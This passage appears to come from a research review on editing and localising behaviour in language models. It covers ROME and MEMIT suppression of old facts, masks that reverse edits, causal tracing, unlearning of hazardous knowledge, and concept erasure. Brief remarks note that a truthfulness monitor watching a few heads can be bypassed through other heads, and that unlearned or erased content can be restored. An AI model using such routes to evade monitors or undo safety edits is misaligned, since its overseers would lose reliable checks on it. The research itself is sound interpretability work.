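This is good evidence that one layer usually isn't enough, but weaker evidence about where the fact is stored. A layer on the path may retrieve part of the answer, or it may only prepare the name for a later layer or put the answer into a form that attention heads can read. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge all three roles, yet conclude that the fact itself is distributed across the layers' weights, even though their method can't separate storage from preparation.

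When the researchers let the search continue past the point where the answer is normally ready, it found a different path for 80.1% of the Llama prompts and 82.7% of the Qwen prompts. These paths were longer, averaging 9.5 steps in Llama and 10.5 in Qwen, and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18 respectively. For about a third of the prompts, they could join the start of the first path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer.

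It is unclear whether the intact model ever uses these alternatives. Hochman and colleagues suggest that they may be leftovers from training that play no part in normal processing. They are best understood as routes the model can use when forced to, much like the backup heads that take over after an ablation. The depth of the alternatives depends on the method. When the skipped layers held an earlier state of Merkel's name instead of Gates's activations, the alternatives ended three or four layers later. The search wasn't exhaustive, so there may be more alternatives.

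Single-layer edits are more puzzling given how early the old answer forms. In Qwen3-8B, the old answer is ready by layer 8 on average, and editors commonly change layers 4 to 8. Many edits must therefore compete with an old answer that is already in the residual stream or soon will be.

### The old fact stays in the model

Overriding the old answer is much easier than removing it. Suppose five layers each add 1 to logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), for a total of 5. Removing the fact would require changing all five layers, but replacing it only requires changing one layer's contribution from 1 to −8. The total is then −4, so the model answers "Rome", although the other four layers still add 4 in favour of "Paris".

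Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether ROME and MEMIT edits leave the old fact in place. They trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that switches off selected weights in the edited matrix. The training objective favored masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, switched off few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original.

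All the edits shared one mask. For ROME, the researchers trained the mask on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 others. The same pattern of zeros can't contain the answers to thousands of unrelated questions, especially ones it wasn't trained on. So if the old answers return, they must come from knowledge still in the model.

They usually did return. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7% of the time. With it, they preferred the old answer for most of the unseen edits:

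| Model | ROME edits reversed | MEMIT edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 70% |

The masks switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited matrix. They also worked on types of fact absent from their training, reversing 77% of such ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. Only 18% of the weights they removed were among those ROME had changed most, so the masks didn't simply undo the largest changes.

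To see how the edits worked, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block contributed 4.55 to the new answer, compared with 0.13 to the old answer before editing. Later attention layers also contributed much more than usual. In Llama, the effect at the edited layer was weaker, but attention contributions rose sharply around layers 19 to 21. The later MLP blocks behaved much as before. The mask removed the extra attention contributions and left most of the MLP contributions unchanged.

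They conclude that the edits draw excess attention to a strong new signal, which suppresses the old fact. The suppression is well supported, but the evidence about attention is less direct. These measurements show what the attention layers wrote. A head can write more of the new answer because there is more of it to copy, even if it attends to the subject no more than before. The Llama results are also harder to interpret, because the answer's average probability was only 0.02% even after a ROME edit.

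Another test applied the mask while ROME was making its edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits depend on the weights that the mask switches off. Since 38% of edits still succeeded without those weights, this shared mechanism is important but not strictly necessary.

The size of the signal may partly reflect how people run these methods. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that most editors search for the new value with an inherited step size of 0.5, which is very large. In Llama 3.1 8B, this produced vectors far longer than any the model normally uses. Reducing the step size to 0.01 gave vectors of normal length and made MEMIT's edits interfere less with other facts. Nobody seems to have trained a mask on edits made with the smaller step size, and these may suppress the old fact differently.

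### Do the edits reach related facts?

ROME and MEMIT do well on efficacy and rewording. The harder part of generalisation is getting the consequences of the new fact right, which RippleEdits tests. According to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), these tests cover other names for the subject, facts that follow logically from the edit, questions that combine it with a second fact, and facts that should stay the same.

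Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, report scores of this kind for GPT-J. The last column is for a method that supplies the new information in the prompt and leaves the weights alone:

| Test | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Information in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 21.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Other names for the subject | 21.7% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 98.0% |
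| Logical consequences | 14.8% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 59.0% |
| Two-step questions | 18.6% | 29.2% | 25.9% | 61.5% |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | – | 37.4% | 53.2% | 60.6% |

The edited models score almost the same as the unedited one on logical consequences. The last column shows that GPT-J can work out many of these consequences when the new information is in its prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability can't fully explain the failure. Pan and colleagues developed a more precise method that changes only the neurons most closely linked to the old answer. It kept 84.2% of the other facts about the subject unchanged but scored only 17.5% on logical consequences, so the added precision didn't make the edit spread to the facts it should affect.

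Suppression gives one explanation. If the edit only outweighs the old answer when the Eiffel Tower's key appears, the rest of what the model knows about Paris and its landmarks stays the same. Ye and colleagues argue more generally that the edit request doesn't specify what should happen elsewhere. A model that has learned "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and a model that has learned to say "Rome" whenever the tower comes up can complete the edited sentence equally well, so which one results depends on the details of the editing method.

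### Questions that take several steps

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested edited models on questions that combine two to four facts. GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly after ROME edits but 12.5% of multi-step ones. After MEMIT edits, the scores were 46.8% and 8.5%.

One two-step question goes from the video game *Crysis 2* to its developer, Crytek, and then from Crytek to English. Its circuit used components that were not in the circuit for the second step asked directly. These additional components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and an edit aimed at the direct question does not change them.

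The formula for ROME suggests a further reason. If the edited fact is about Crytek, a prompt that mentions only *Crysis 2* doesn't contain that name, so the key that triggers the edit may never appear at the edited layer. If the model infers "Crytek" only in a later layer, the edit has no effect, and the model has to use whatever the later layers store. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained small changes to components throughout the multi-step circuit, accuracy on these questions rose to 49.0%.

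Newer models can avoid the problem by writing out their reasoning. Ye and colleagues asked edited chat models multi-step questions as a user would. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, up from 6.4 before editing. An AI judge gave the scores, which closely matched human ratings. Most answers received either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%).

Of the correct answers, 81.3% went through the steps one at a time. Once a model has written that the tower is in Rome, it can use that statement like any other text. So part of the failure to generalise is a failure to combine facts before the model writes its first word. The problem remains, however, because a quarter of the answers did not use the new fact at all. Even when a model writes out its steps, it still depends on the edited question coming up somewhere in its reasoning.

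### Damage to other behaviour

The same edit can look specific on one test and not on another. ROME does well on CounterFact's questions about other subjects. But its key depends only on the subject, so its side effects fall mostly on other facts about the edited subject, which those questions don't test.

Ye and colleagues measured both in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked something else about the edited subject, the model ranked the edit's new answer above the correct one in 57% of cases after ROME edits and 73% after MEMIT edits, compared with 2% before. For the Eiffel Tower, this would mean answering "Rome" when asked who designed it. When the question was about a different subject but the same kind of fact, the rates were 16% and 18%, compared with 10% before.

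Some edits also damage the model's general ability to write. Holmov and colleagues found that a single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and one raised it to more than 21 million. Perplexity rose much less in the newer models, on average from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen. MEMIT barely affected GPT-2 XL even with 1,000 edits at once.

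### Durability and repeated edits

An edit that suppresses a fact is likely to be fragile, since anything that weakens the new signal or strengthens the old one can reverse it. This fits earlier findings that mentioning the old answer, or adding a short trained prefix, often brings it back. Unlike these methods, the mask lets someone with access to the weights reverse edits without knowing which facts were changed.

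Repeated editing causes a different kind of damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a gradual decline in accuracy on neighbouring facts as edits accumulate, followed by a sudden collapse. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, both failed within about 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B when applied one edit at a time. MEMIT could still handle 10,000 edits applied all at once.

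Their explanation is that making edits one at a time lets the weights grow. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, each may change the weights by about the same amount, so the limit on the total change after t edits grows in proportion to t. Some methods add the keys of earlier edits to C, which makes each new change smaller. The tth change is then at most about 1/t the size of the first, so the limit on the total grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which is roughly the logarithm of t. Solving for all the edits together, starting from the original weights, keeps the total change below a fixed limit. These are worst-case limits, but in the experiments too, the weights grew most with the first kind of method and least with the third.

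Liu and colleagues got the third result while making edits one at a time. Their method keeps a running total of the keys and corrects the combined solution after each edit. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 91.3% of the edited facts on CounterFact and scored 70.5% on MMLU, down slightly from 72.5% after 1,000 edits.

The edits also generalised poorly. The model gave the new answer to 54.4% of rephrased prompts after the first 1,000 edits and 49.0% after 10,000. On questions that the edits should have left alone, it kept its original answer 11.3% of the time after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. Most of the shortfall in both scores was already present after the first 1,000 edits, so the next 9,000 can't have caused it.

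## Does locating a behaviour tell an editor where to edit?

Experiments have undermined the assumption that the best place to edit a behaviour is in the components it is found to depend on. They have also undermined the reverse inference, which researchers often make, that a behaviour was located in a component if editing that component changes the behaviour. Still, how a researcher locates a behaviour can affect how well an edit generalises and how much else it damages, even when it has no effect on whether the edit works on its original prompt.

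### Tracing a fact doesn't show which layer to edit

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME using causal tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether, for individual facts, the layers with the strongest tracing effects are also the layers where editing works. They used GPT-J and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9, but for many of these facts the tracing effect was strongest in other layers, for example 16 to 20.

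For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer as the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) ÷ (clean probability − noisy probability)

They also edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success by the probability of the new answer:

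edit success = (probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 50% on the clean prompt, 10% with noise and 30% after restoration. The tracing effect is then 0.5. If an edit at that layer raises the new answer from 2% to 99%, its success is 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99.

Tracing effects were a poor guide to where edits would succeed. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

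Most of the variance behind the 94.7% must come from failures at the last layer, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. With nearly all other edits succeeding, there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little on scores with more room for improvement. On rephrased prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. On neighbouring subjects, which test specificity, the two together explained only 1.5%.

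Hase and colleagues considered another explanation, that every layer holds part of each fact, which would make any layer a reasonable place to edit. To test this, they repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points.

The other explanation was that replacing a fact is too different from what tracing measures. To test this, the researchers tried erasing and strengthening facts instead, using several editing methods. Tracing predicted edit success best when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task with no practical value. Even then, it explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in edit success.

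The likely reason is that an edit to one layer can outweigh what the other layers contribute, wherever the fact was stored before the edit. Causal tracing was still useful for choosing the token position, since ROME works better on average when it edits the representation of the subject's last token than when it edits that of another token.

### Depth matters, but there is no best depth

An editor can also choose a layer by trying several. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LSTMem*, did this with Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 24 layers. They trained low-rank updates to the attention weights in one third of the layers at a time, with the same number of trainable weights in each third. In runs of up to 512 consecutive edits, they inserted 19,086 facts and tested each one immediately:

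| Layers edited | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.9% | 51.6% | 94.4% |
| 9–16 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 92.7% |
| 17–24 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

Editing the deep layers instead of the middle ones raised accuracy on the edited prompts by less than two percentage points but lowered accuracy on unrelated facts by 18 points, even though the training objective explicitly protected the unrelated answers used in the test. The middle layers gave the best balance.

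The best depth also depends on what the model has to learn. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained low-rank updates in an early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B, or in all layers. For new facts, late updates reached 63.1% accuracy on questions that went beyond the training examples, and early updates reached 20.4%. Late updates beat early ones on this measure in all five models tested. But for new words with familiar meanings, early updates taught the word itself better, with 97.2% accuracy, about 21 points higher than late updates.

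A third task trained the model to respond in a certain way only under certain conditions. Updating late layers was slightly better at teaching the response, but updating middle layers was much better at teaching the model when to withhold it (85.8% against 64.2%). An editor who tested only whether the model had learned the response would wrongly choose the late layers.

Updating all the layers usually generalised best, but it wasn't always the most specific. For new facts, updating every layer raised accuracy on the harder questions to 82.0%, but updating the late layers scored 24 points higher on not applying a fact where it didn't belong.

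The best depth for an edit can differ even between two tests of specificity. Hase and colleagues found that edits in later layers generally changed GPT-J's descriptions of the edited subject less, whereas in Qwen3.5-2B edits in the deep layers did the most damage to unrelated facts. These experiments used different models and editing methods, so they don't establish a rule for either measure. But they show that an editor can learn a lot from a small trial at several depths without knowing anything about the circuit.

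### Successful edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, measured on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

Inference-time intervention, an existing method, trains a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds a fixed vector to each head's output as the model writes. Wang and Veitch compared these 16 heads with 16 sets of randomly chosen heads. The selected heads did much better on a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, and the random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

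The comparison between selected and random heads was unfair, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. The vector for each head is the difference between its average outputs on true and false answers. If a head's classifier is inaccurate, this difference may be mostly noise, so the method applies a worse edit to random heads than to selected ones.

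A fairer test applies the best possible edit at each location. Wang and Veitch approximated this by training a rank-one update that favours truthful answers over false ones. If h is the residual stream after a layer's attention heads, the update changes it to

h′ = h + (a · o) Σᵢ Wᵢbᵢ

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, Wᵢ is the matrix through which head i writes to the residual stream, and a and bᵢ are vectors that training adjusts. Setting bᵢ to zero for all other heads means that the edit writes only through the chosen ones.

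Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as training the same kind of update across all the model's heads, but editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective alone. None of the five had an accurate classifier. If the sample is representative, around 200 of the model's heads could each control truthfulness on its own.

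Location mattered somewhat, since the other 19 heads were less effective, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage when the test compared the probabilities of ready-made answers instead of having the model write its own. The edit was also only partly confined to the chosen heads, because its strength, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer. But an edit at one head can't show that truthfulness is located there if the same edit works equally well at several unrelated heads.

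### Why control isn't evidence of a bottleneck

A component can have a lot of leverage over an output that doesn't normally depend on it. Suppose several components each add directly to a logit difference L, and component i adds cᵢ. Removing the component and editing it to add an extra amount δ give different results:

after removal: L − cᵢ

after the edit: L + δ

The result of removing a component depends on its original contribution, cᵢ, which does not affect the result of the edit. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit difference and five others add nothing. Removing the first head destroys the behaviour, and removing any of the others has no effect. Yet an edit that adds −8 through any of the six heads changes the logit difference from 4 to −4.

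In a real model, later components respond to the edit, so the sum isn't this simple. Some components can also write more easily than others in the direction that matters, which may be why only some of the random heads worked. But a successful edit shows only that a component can change the output, and testing whether it is a bottleneck requires removing it. Wang and Veitch edited heads without removing them, so we can't tell from their results which heads truthfulness normally depends on, or whether it has a bottleneck.

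Dependence doesn't guarantee a useful place to edit either, as the failed attempt to train only super weights showed.

The distinction matters for monitoring as well as editing. Wang and Veitch point out that someone who monitors truthfulness by watching a few heads needs to know that those heads are necessary for it. Otherwise, a change made through other heads could alter the model's answers undetected.

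### Editing where the model looks up a fact

Causal tracing finds components by their effect on the final answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) calls this output tracing and compares it with a method that looks for an intermediate step. If a model recalls facts by first retrieving information about the subject in MLP blocks and then extracting the answer in later components, output tracing may favour the later components because they affect the answer more directly.

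Guo and colleagues tested this with facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained classifiers to read the sport from the residual stream after each layer. Accuracy rose quickly across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they treated the MLP blocks in these layers as the fact-lookup mechanism.

They then fine-tuned only the selected components, keeping the number of trainable weights the same for fact lookup, output tracing and random selection. In one test, they trained the models to forget which athletes play basketball while keeping other facts. They asked about the forgotten athletes in the format used for training and in multiple-choice questions:

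| Components trained | Accuracy, training format | Accuracy, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

(Attribution patching is a faster approximation of activation patching.)

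After edits guided by attribution patching, the model could still recall most of the facts in multiple-choice questions, even though they seemed completely removed in the training format. This fits the two-stage account, because an edit to the extraction stage may block one format and leave the stored fact available in others.

Replacing athletes' sports with different ones gave similar results. All the methods did about equally well in the training format, but on multiple-choice questions the models with fact-lookup edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. Guo and colleagues also applied classifiers to the edited models' activations. After edits guided by output tracing, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy.

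To test whether the edits would last, the researchers retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of their original accuracy on the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who found that output tracing doesn't help to choose which layer to edit. Guo and colleagues found that editing where output tracing pointed was no better than training the whole model, and often worse. In both studies, location hardly mattered on the prompts used for editing, apart from a few poor choices such as the last layer. Targeting fact lookup worked better only when the question changed format or someone tried to restore the old answers.

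Fact lookup has a smaller advantage over editing without locating anything than it has over causal tracing. In the basketball test, training the whole model left 19.6% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not far from the 11.0% for fact lookup. In the retraining test, whole-model edits and even random selections were competitive with fact lookup. Much of the contrast between 63% and 20% is therefore due to how badly causal tracing did.

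Depth is another possible explanation. The fact-lookup blocks were all in early layers, while output tracing mostly chose later ones. Training the fact-lookup blocks also beat training randomly chosen MLP blocks on multiple-choice questions, so training just any MLP blocks isn't enough. But the random blocks could come from any depth, so this comparison doesn't rule out depth. Early MLP blocks might be a good place to overwrite known facts even without locating the lookup mechanism first.

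### Do circuits stay where researchers found them?

A circuit search identifies which components matter before the edit, but fine-tuning may change which ones matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that localisation is therefore a poor guide for training attention circuits and a better one for training MLP circuits.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on various tasks while trying to preserve performance on another, and repeated the circuit search throughout training. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the importance of every connection:

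distance = Σ |importance after − importance before|

Importance here is how much the model's output changes when they patch the connection. For Mistral-7B, these were the distances in the paper's units:

| Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Factual statements (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Factual questions (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 |

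Attention moved more than the MLP blocks in all four tasks, and both moved less in the factual tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits for skills, which depend more on attention, move, while knowledge stays in the MLP blocks. Circuits moved even for questions that the model had answered perfectly before training.

Some of this movement may be noise. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches of an unchanged model can return quite different circuits. Chen and colleagues measured a similar instability by comparing circuits from different samples of the same data. The rank correlation between samples was 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for MLP connections when the task was continuing a repeated sequence, and at least 0.86 for both on the factual tasks. The circuits that seemed to move most were also the hardest to measure consistently.

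#### Located and random components

A more direct test is whether training located components works better than training random ones. Chen and colleagues compared training all the weights, 800 located components, and 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP. On arithmetic, restricting training to 800 components improved accuracy, but the located components did not do substantially better than the random ones. They report an advantage only when they expanded the circuit to between 3,000 and 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total.

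They then trained models to forget either hazardous biological knowledge or how to continue repeated sequences, while preserving performance on science questions. "Forgotten" is the error rate on the unwanted task, and "kept" is accuracy on the science questions:

| Components trained | Biology forgotten | Kept | Sequences forgotten | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
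| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The differences are in the predicted direction. For biology, the located components beat random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on the preserved task, compared with 0.3 and 0.8 for sequences. But even the gains for biology are too small to explain why other studies report that located components do far better than random ones.

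An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence for the timing problem. They first trained a model freely on arithmetic and located the circuit in the trained model. They then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the preserved task, which suggests that the ordinary circuit search misses components that become important later. The method isn't practical, because an editor has to finish the training to find out where to train.

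#### What movement can and can't explain

The distinction between attention and MLP blocks fits two of the earlier results. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned MLP blocks that held factual knowledge, and choosing those blocks helped. Wang and Veitch trained updates through attention heads, and updating the heads they selected made the model's own answers no more truthful than updating random heads did.

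But circuit movement can't explain what Hase and colleagues found. They studied facts in MLP blocks, where circuits are thought to stay in place, and ROME makes one calculated change instead of training the model step by step, so the circuit has little chance to move. Tracing still failed to predict which layer would be best to edit. Movement also doesn't explain why causal tracing did so much worse than fact lookup on the same athletes. The results evidently also depend on what the search measures and on whether many components can control the same output. Even the truthfulness result can be explained without movement, because choosing the right head matters little if many heads can produce the change.

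### What localisation can improve

The best case for localisation is that it can limit an edit's damage to other behaviour. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds one circuit for the knowledge to remove and another for a task to preserve. A logic solver then separates the components needed only for the unwanted knowledge from those needed for both. The method trains the first group only to forget, and the second to forget while preserving the task.

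In one test, Zephyr-7B had to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks while still recognising whether a text was positive or negative. CLUE was compared with training the whole model using the same method of forgetting:

| | Cyberattack questions wrong | Sentiment task | Seven unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Whole model trained | 67.2% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
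| CLUE | 73.3% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE's advantage was 6 points on forgetting and 28 points on the preserved task. A further experiment isolated the effect of location more clearly by letting the second stage of training change every weight instead of only the shared components. Accuracy on the sentiment task fell by 26 points, while forgetting hardly changed.

The last column shows that average accuracy on the seven unrelated tests fell by more than 23 points even with CLUE, which still changed 58% of the model's parameters. CLUE protected the behaviour for which it had a circuit and training examples, but not most others. The comparison also didn't include an equally large random selection of weights, so part of the benefit may come from training fewer weights. On arithmetic, random restrictions worked about as well as located ones.

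There is less evidence on durability. Fact-lookup edits resisted retraining much better than edits guided by causal tracing, but not clearly better than whole-model edits. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% accuracy after any of the edits, so that test was a poor way to compare the methods' durability.

To find out whether localisation helped, an editor should repeat the edit on random components of the same kind, number and depth. The comparison should include new question formats, unrelated tasks and retraining, because edits in many different places can succeed on the original prompt.

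## What can be done when a behaviour is spread across layers?

An edit to one layer, or to several as in MEMIT, can outweigh what the other layers contribute to a behaviour but mostly leaves it in the model. One alternative is to erase the signal that the layers share, at every layer. Another is to divide the weight matrices into smaller units and look for one that does most of the work. Developers who haven't yet trained the model can also train it so that the capability ends up in a part they can delete. These approaches differ in how far researchers have tested them and in whether they work on a finished model:

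| Approach | Largest test | Works on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a concept at every layer | 30 billion weights | Yes |
| Edit one small unit of a weight matrix | GPT-2 small | Yes |
| Confine a capability to a removable part | 5 billion weights, or 32 billion with adapters | Only for what the model learns afterwards |
| Train with most weights at zero | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Not directly |

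### Erasing the shared signal

In the sum circuit, one subtraction along a shared direction removed the contributions of four heads. In a real model, this kind of subtraction can also remove unrelated information, because different properties of a text are correlated in the activations. Linear concept erasure is designed to remove a concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. To erase gender, for example, the average activation for texts about women must equal the average for texts about men. Many transformations achieve this. The one with the smallest mean squared change is

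r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an activation and μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects them onto the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the concept has only two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − d × (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where d is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together.

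Suppose the activation for each of four biographies consists of two numbers. The second number is 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones. The first is the sum of the second number and a gender signal, which is 1 for women and −1 for men.

| Biography | Activation | First number set to 0 | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, formal | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, informal | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
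| Man, formal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Man, informal | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The average activation is (0, 0), and d is (2, 0). Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the formula turns every activation (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂). This removes the gender signal from the first number but keeps its copy of the second. Setting the first number to zero also removes the gender signal, but it removes the copy too, so the mean squared change is 2 instead of 1.

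Belrose and colleagues tried this on biographies processed by BERT, an older Google language model. Afterwards, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender no better than chance. A profession classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. It had recognised professions at different rates for men and women, and the typical gap fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 15.8 points. This is probably because making the average activations for men and women equal over all biographies doesn't guarantee that they are equal within each profession, so a classifier may still treat male and female nurses differently.

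### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough, since later layers can rebuild it from other token positions or from traces that a linear classifier can't detect. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase it at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing:

1. Collect the activations that enter the first layer on a large sample of labelled text, and fit an eraser to them.
2. Apply the eraser and run the layer on the result.
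3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that enter the next layer, and continue in this way to the last layer.

Each erasure changes what the later layers receive. Erasers fitted to the intact model could therefore miss whatever the later layers rebuild.

The main test erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA 30B, this raised the prediction error from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. An earlier erasure method, which ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.16, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone. Much of its damage must therefore have come from losing other information.

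Even the more precise erasure made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, because almost everything a language model writes depends on grammar. Better erasure can't solve this problem, since removing a concept impairs any other behaviour that depends on it.

#### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Editing a narrower concept can do much less damage. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models which job applicants to interview. Realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates between races or genders, even when the prompt told the model not to discriminate.

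In open models with up to 27 billion weights, they found race and gender directions at each layer by comparing average activations on a separate, synthetic set of texts. They then moved every activation to a neutral position along each direction:

h′ = h − (u · h − b)u

where u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Bias fell below 2.5% in every test, including one in which the only clue to an applicant's race was a college affiliation. Scores on MMLU fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% in Gemma-3.

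When Karvonen and Marks set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, some models, including Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers. Zero can be far from neutral, as it was in the true/false experiments.

#### When a wanted behaviour uses the same direction

A model also needs gender information for legitimate purposes, such as working out whom "she" refers to. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes SPLICE, a method that erases one concept from the activations while preserving their correlation with another.

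Suppose the average activations for women and men differ by (2, 0), and those for nurses and surgeons by (2, 1). Setting the first number to zero erases gender but reduces the difference between the professions to (0, 1). SPLICE can instead turn every activation (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, x₂), which erases gender and leaves the difference between the professions at (2, 1). But if the professions differed by (4, 0), no projection that erases gender could keep that difference, because it would lie entirely along the gender direction.

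SPLICE reduced stereotypes in language models while preserving factual information about gender. In most of the models tested, it also did better than other erasure methods at preserving the ability to match pronouns to people.

All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can detect. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging other information is intractable in general. In these experiments, the methods also act on activations while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can skip the erasure step.

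### Looking for a smaller unit

A behaviour that involves many neurons or heads may still depend on a single unit of another kind. Parameter decomposition looks for such units by writing a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has a read vector v and a write vector u. For an input x, it computes v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output. An editor can change what the piece writes without changing when it responds.

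#### One unit in GPT-2 small

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, require most entries of the read and write vectors to be zero, so that each unit has few connections. They choose the vectors that best reproduce the matrix's output on a small sample of text. Their method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed for the same accuracy. They decomposed single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but tested editing only in GPT-2 small.

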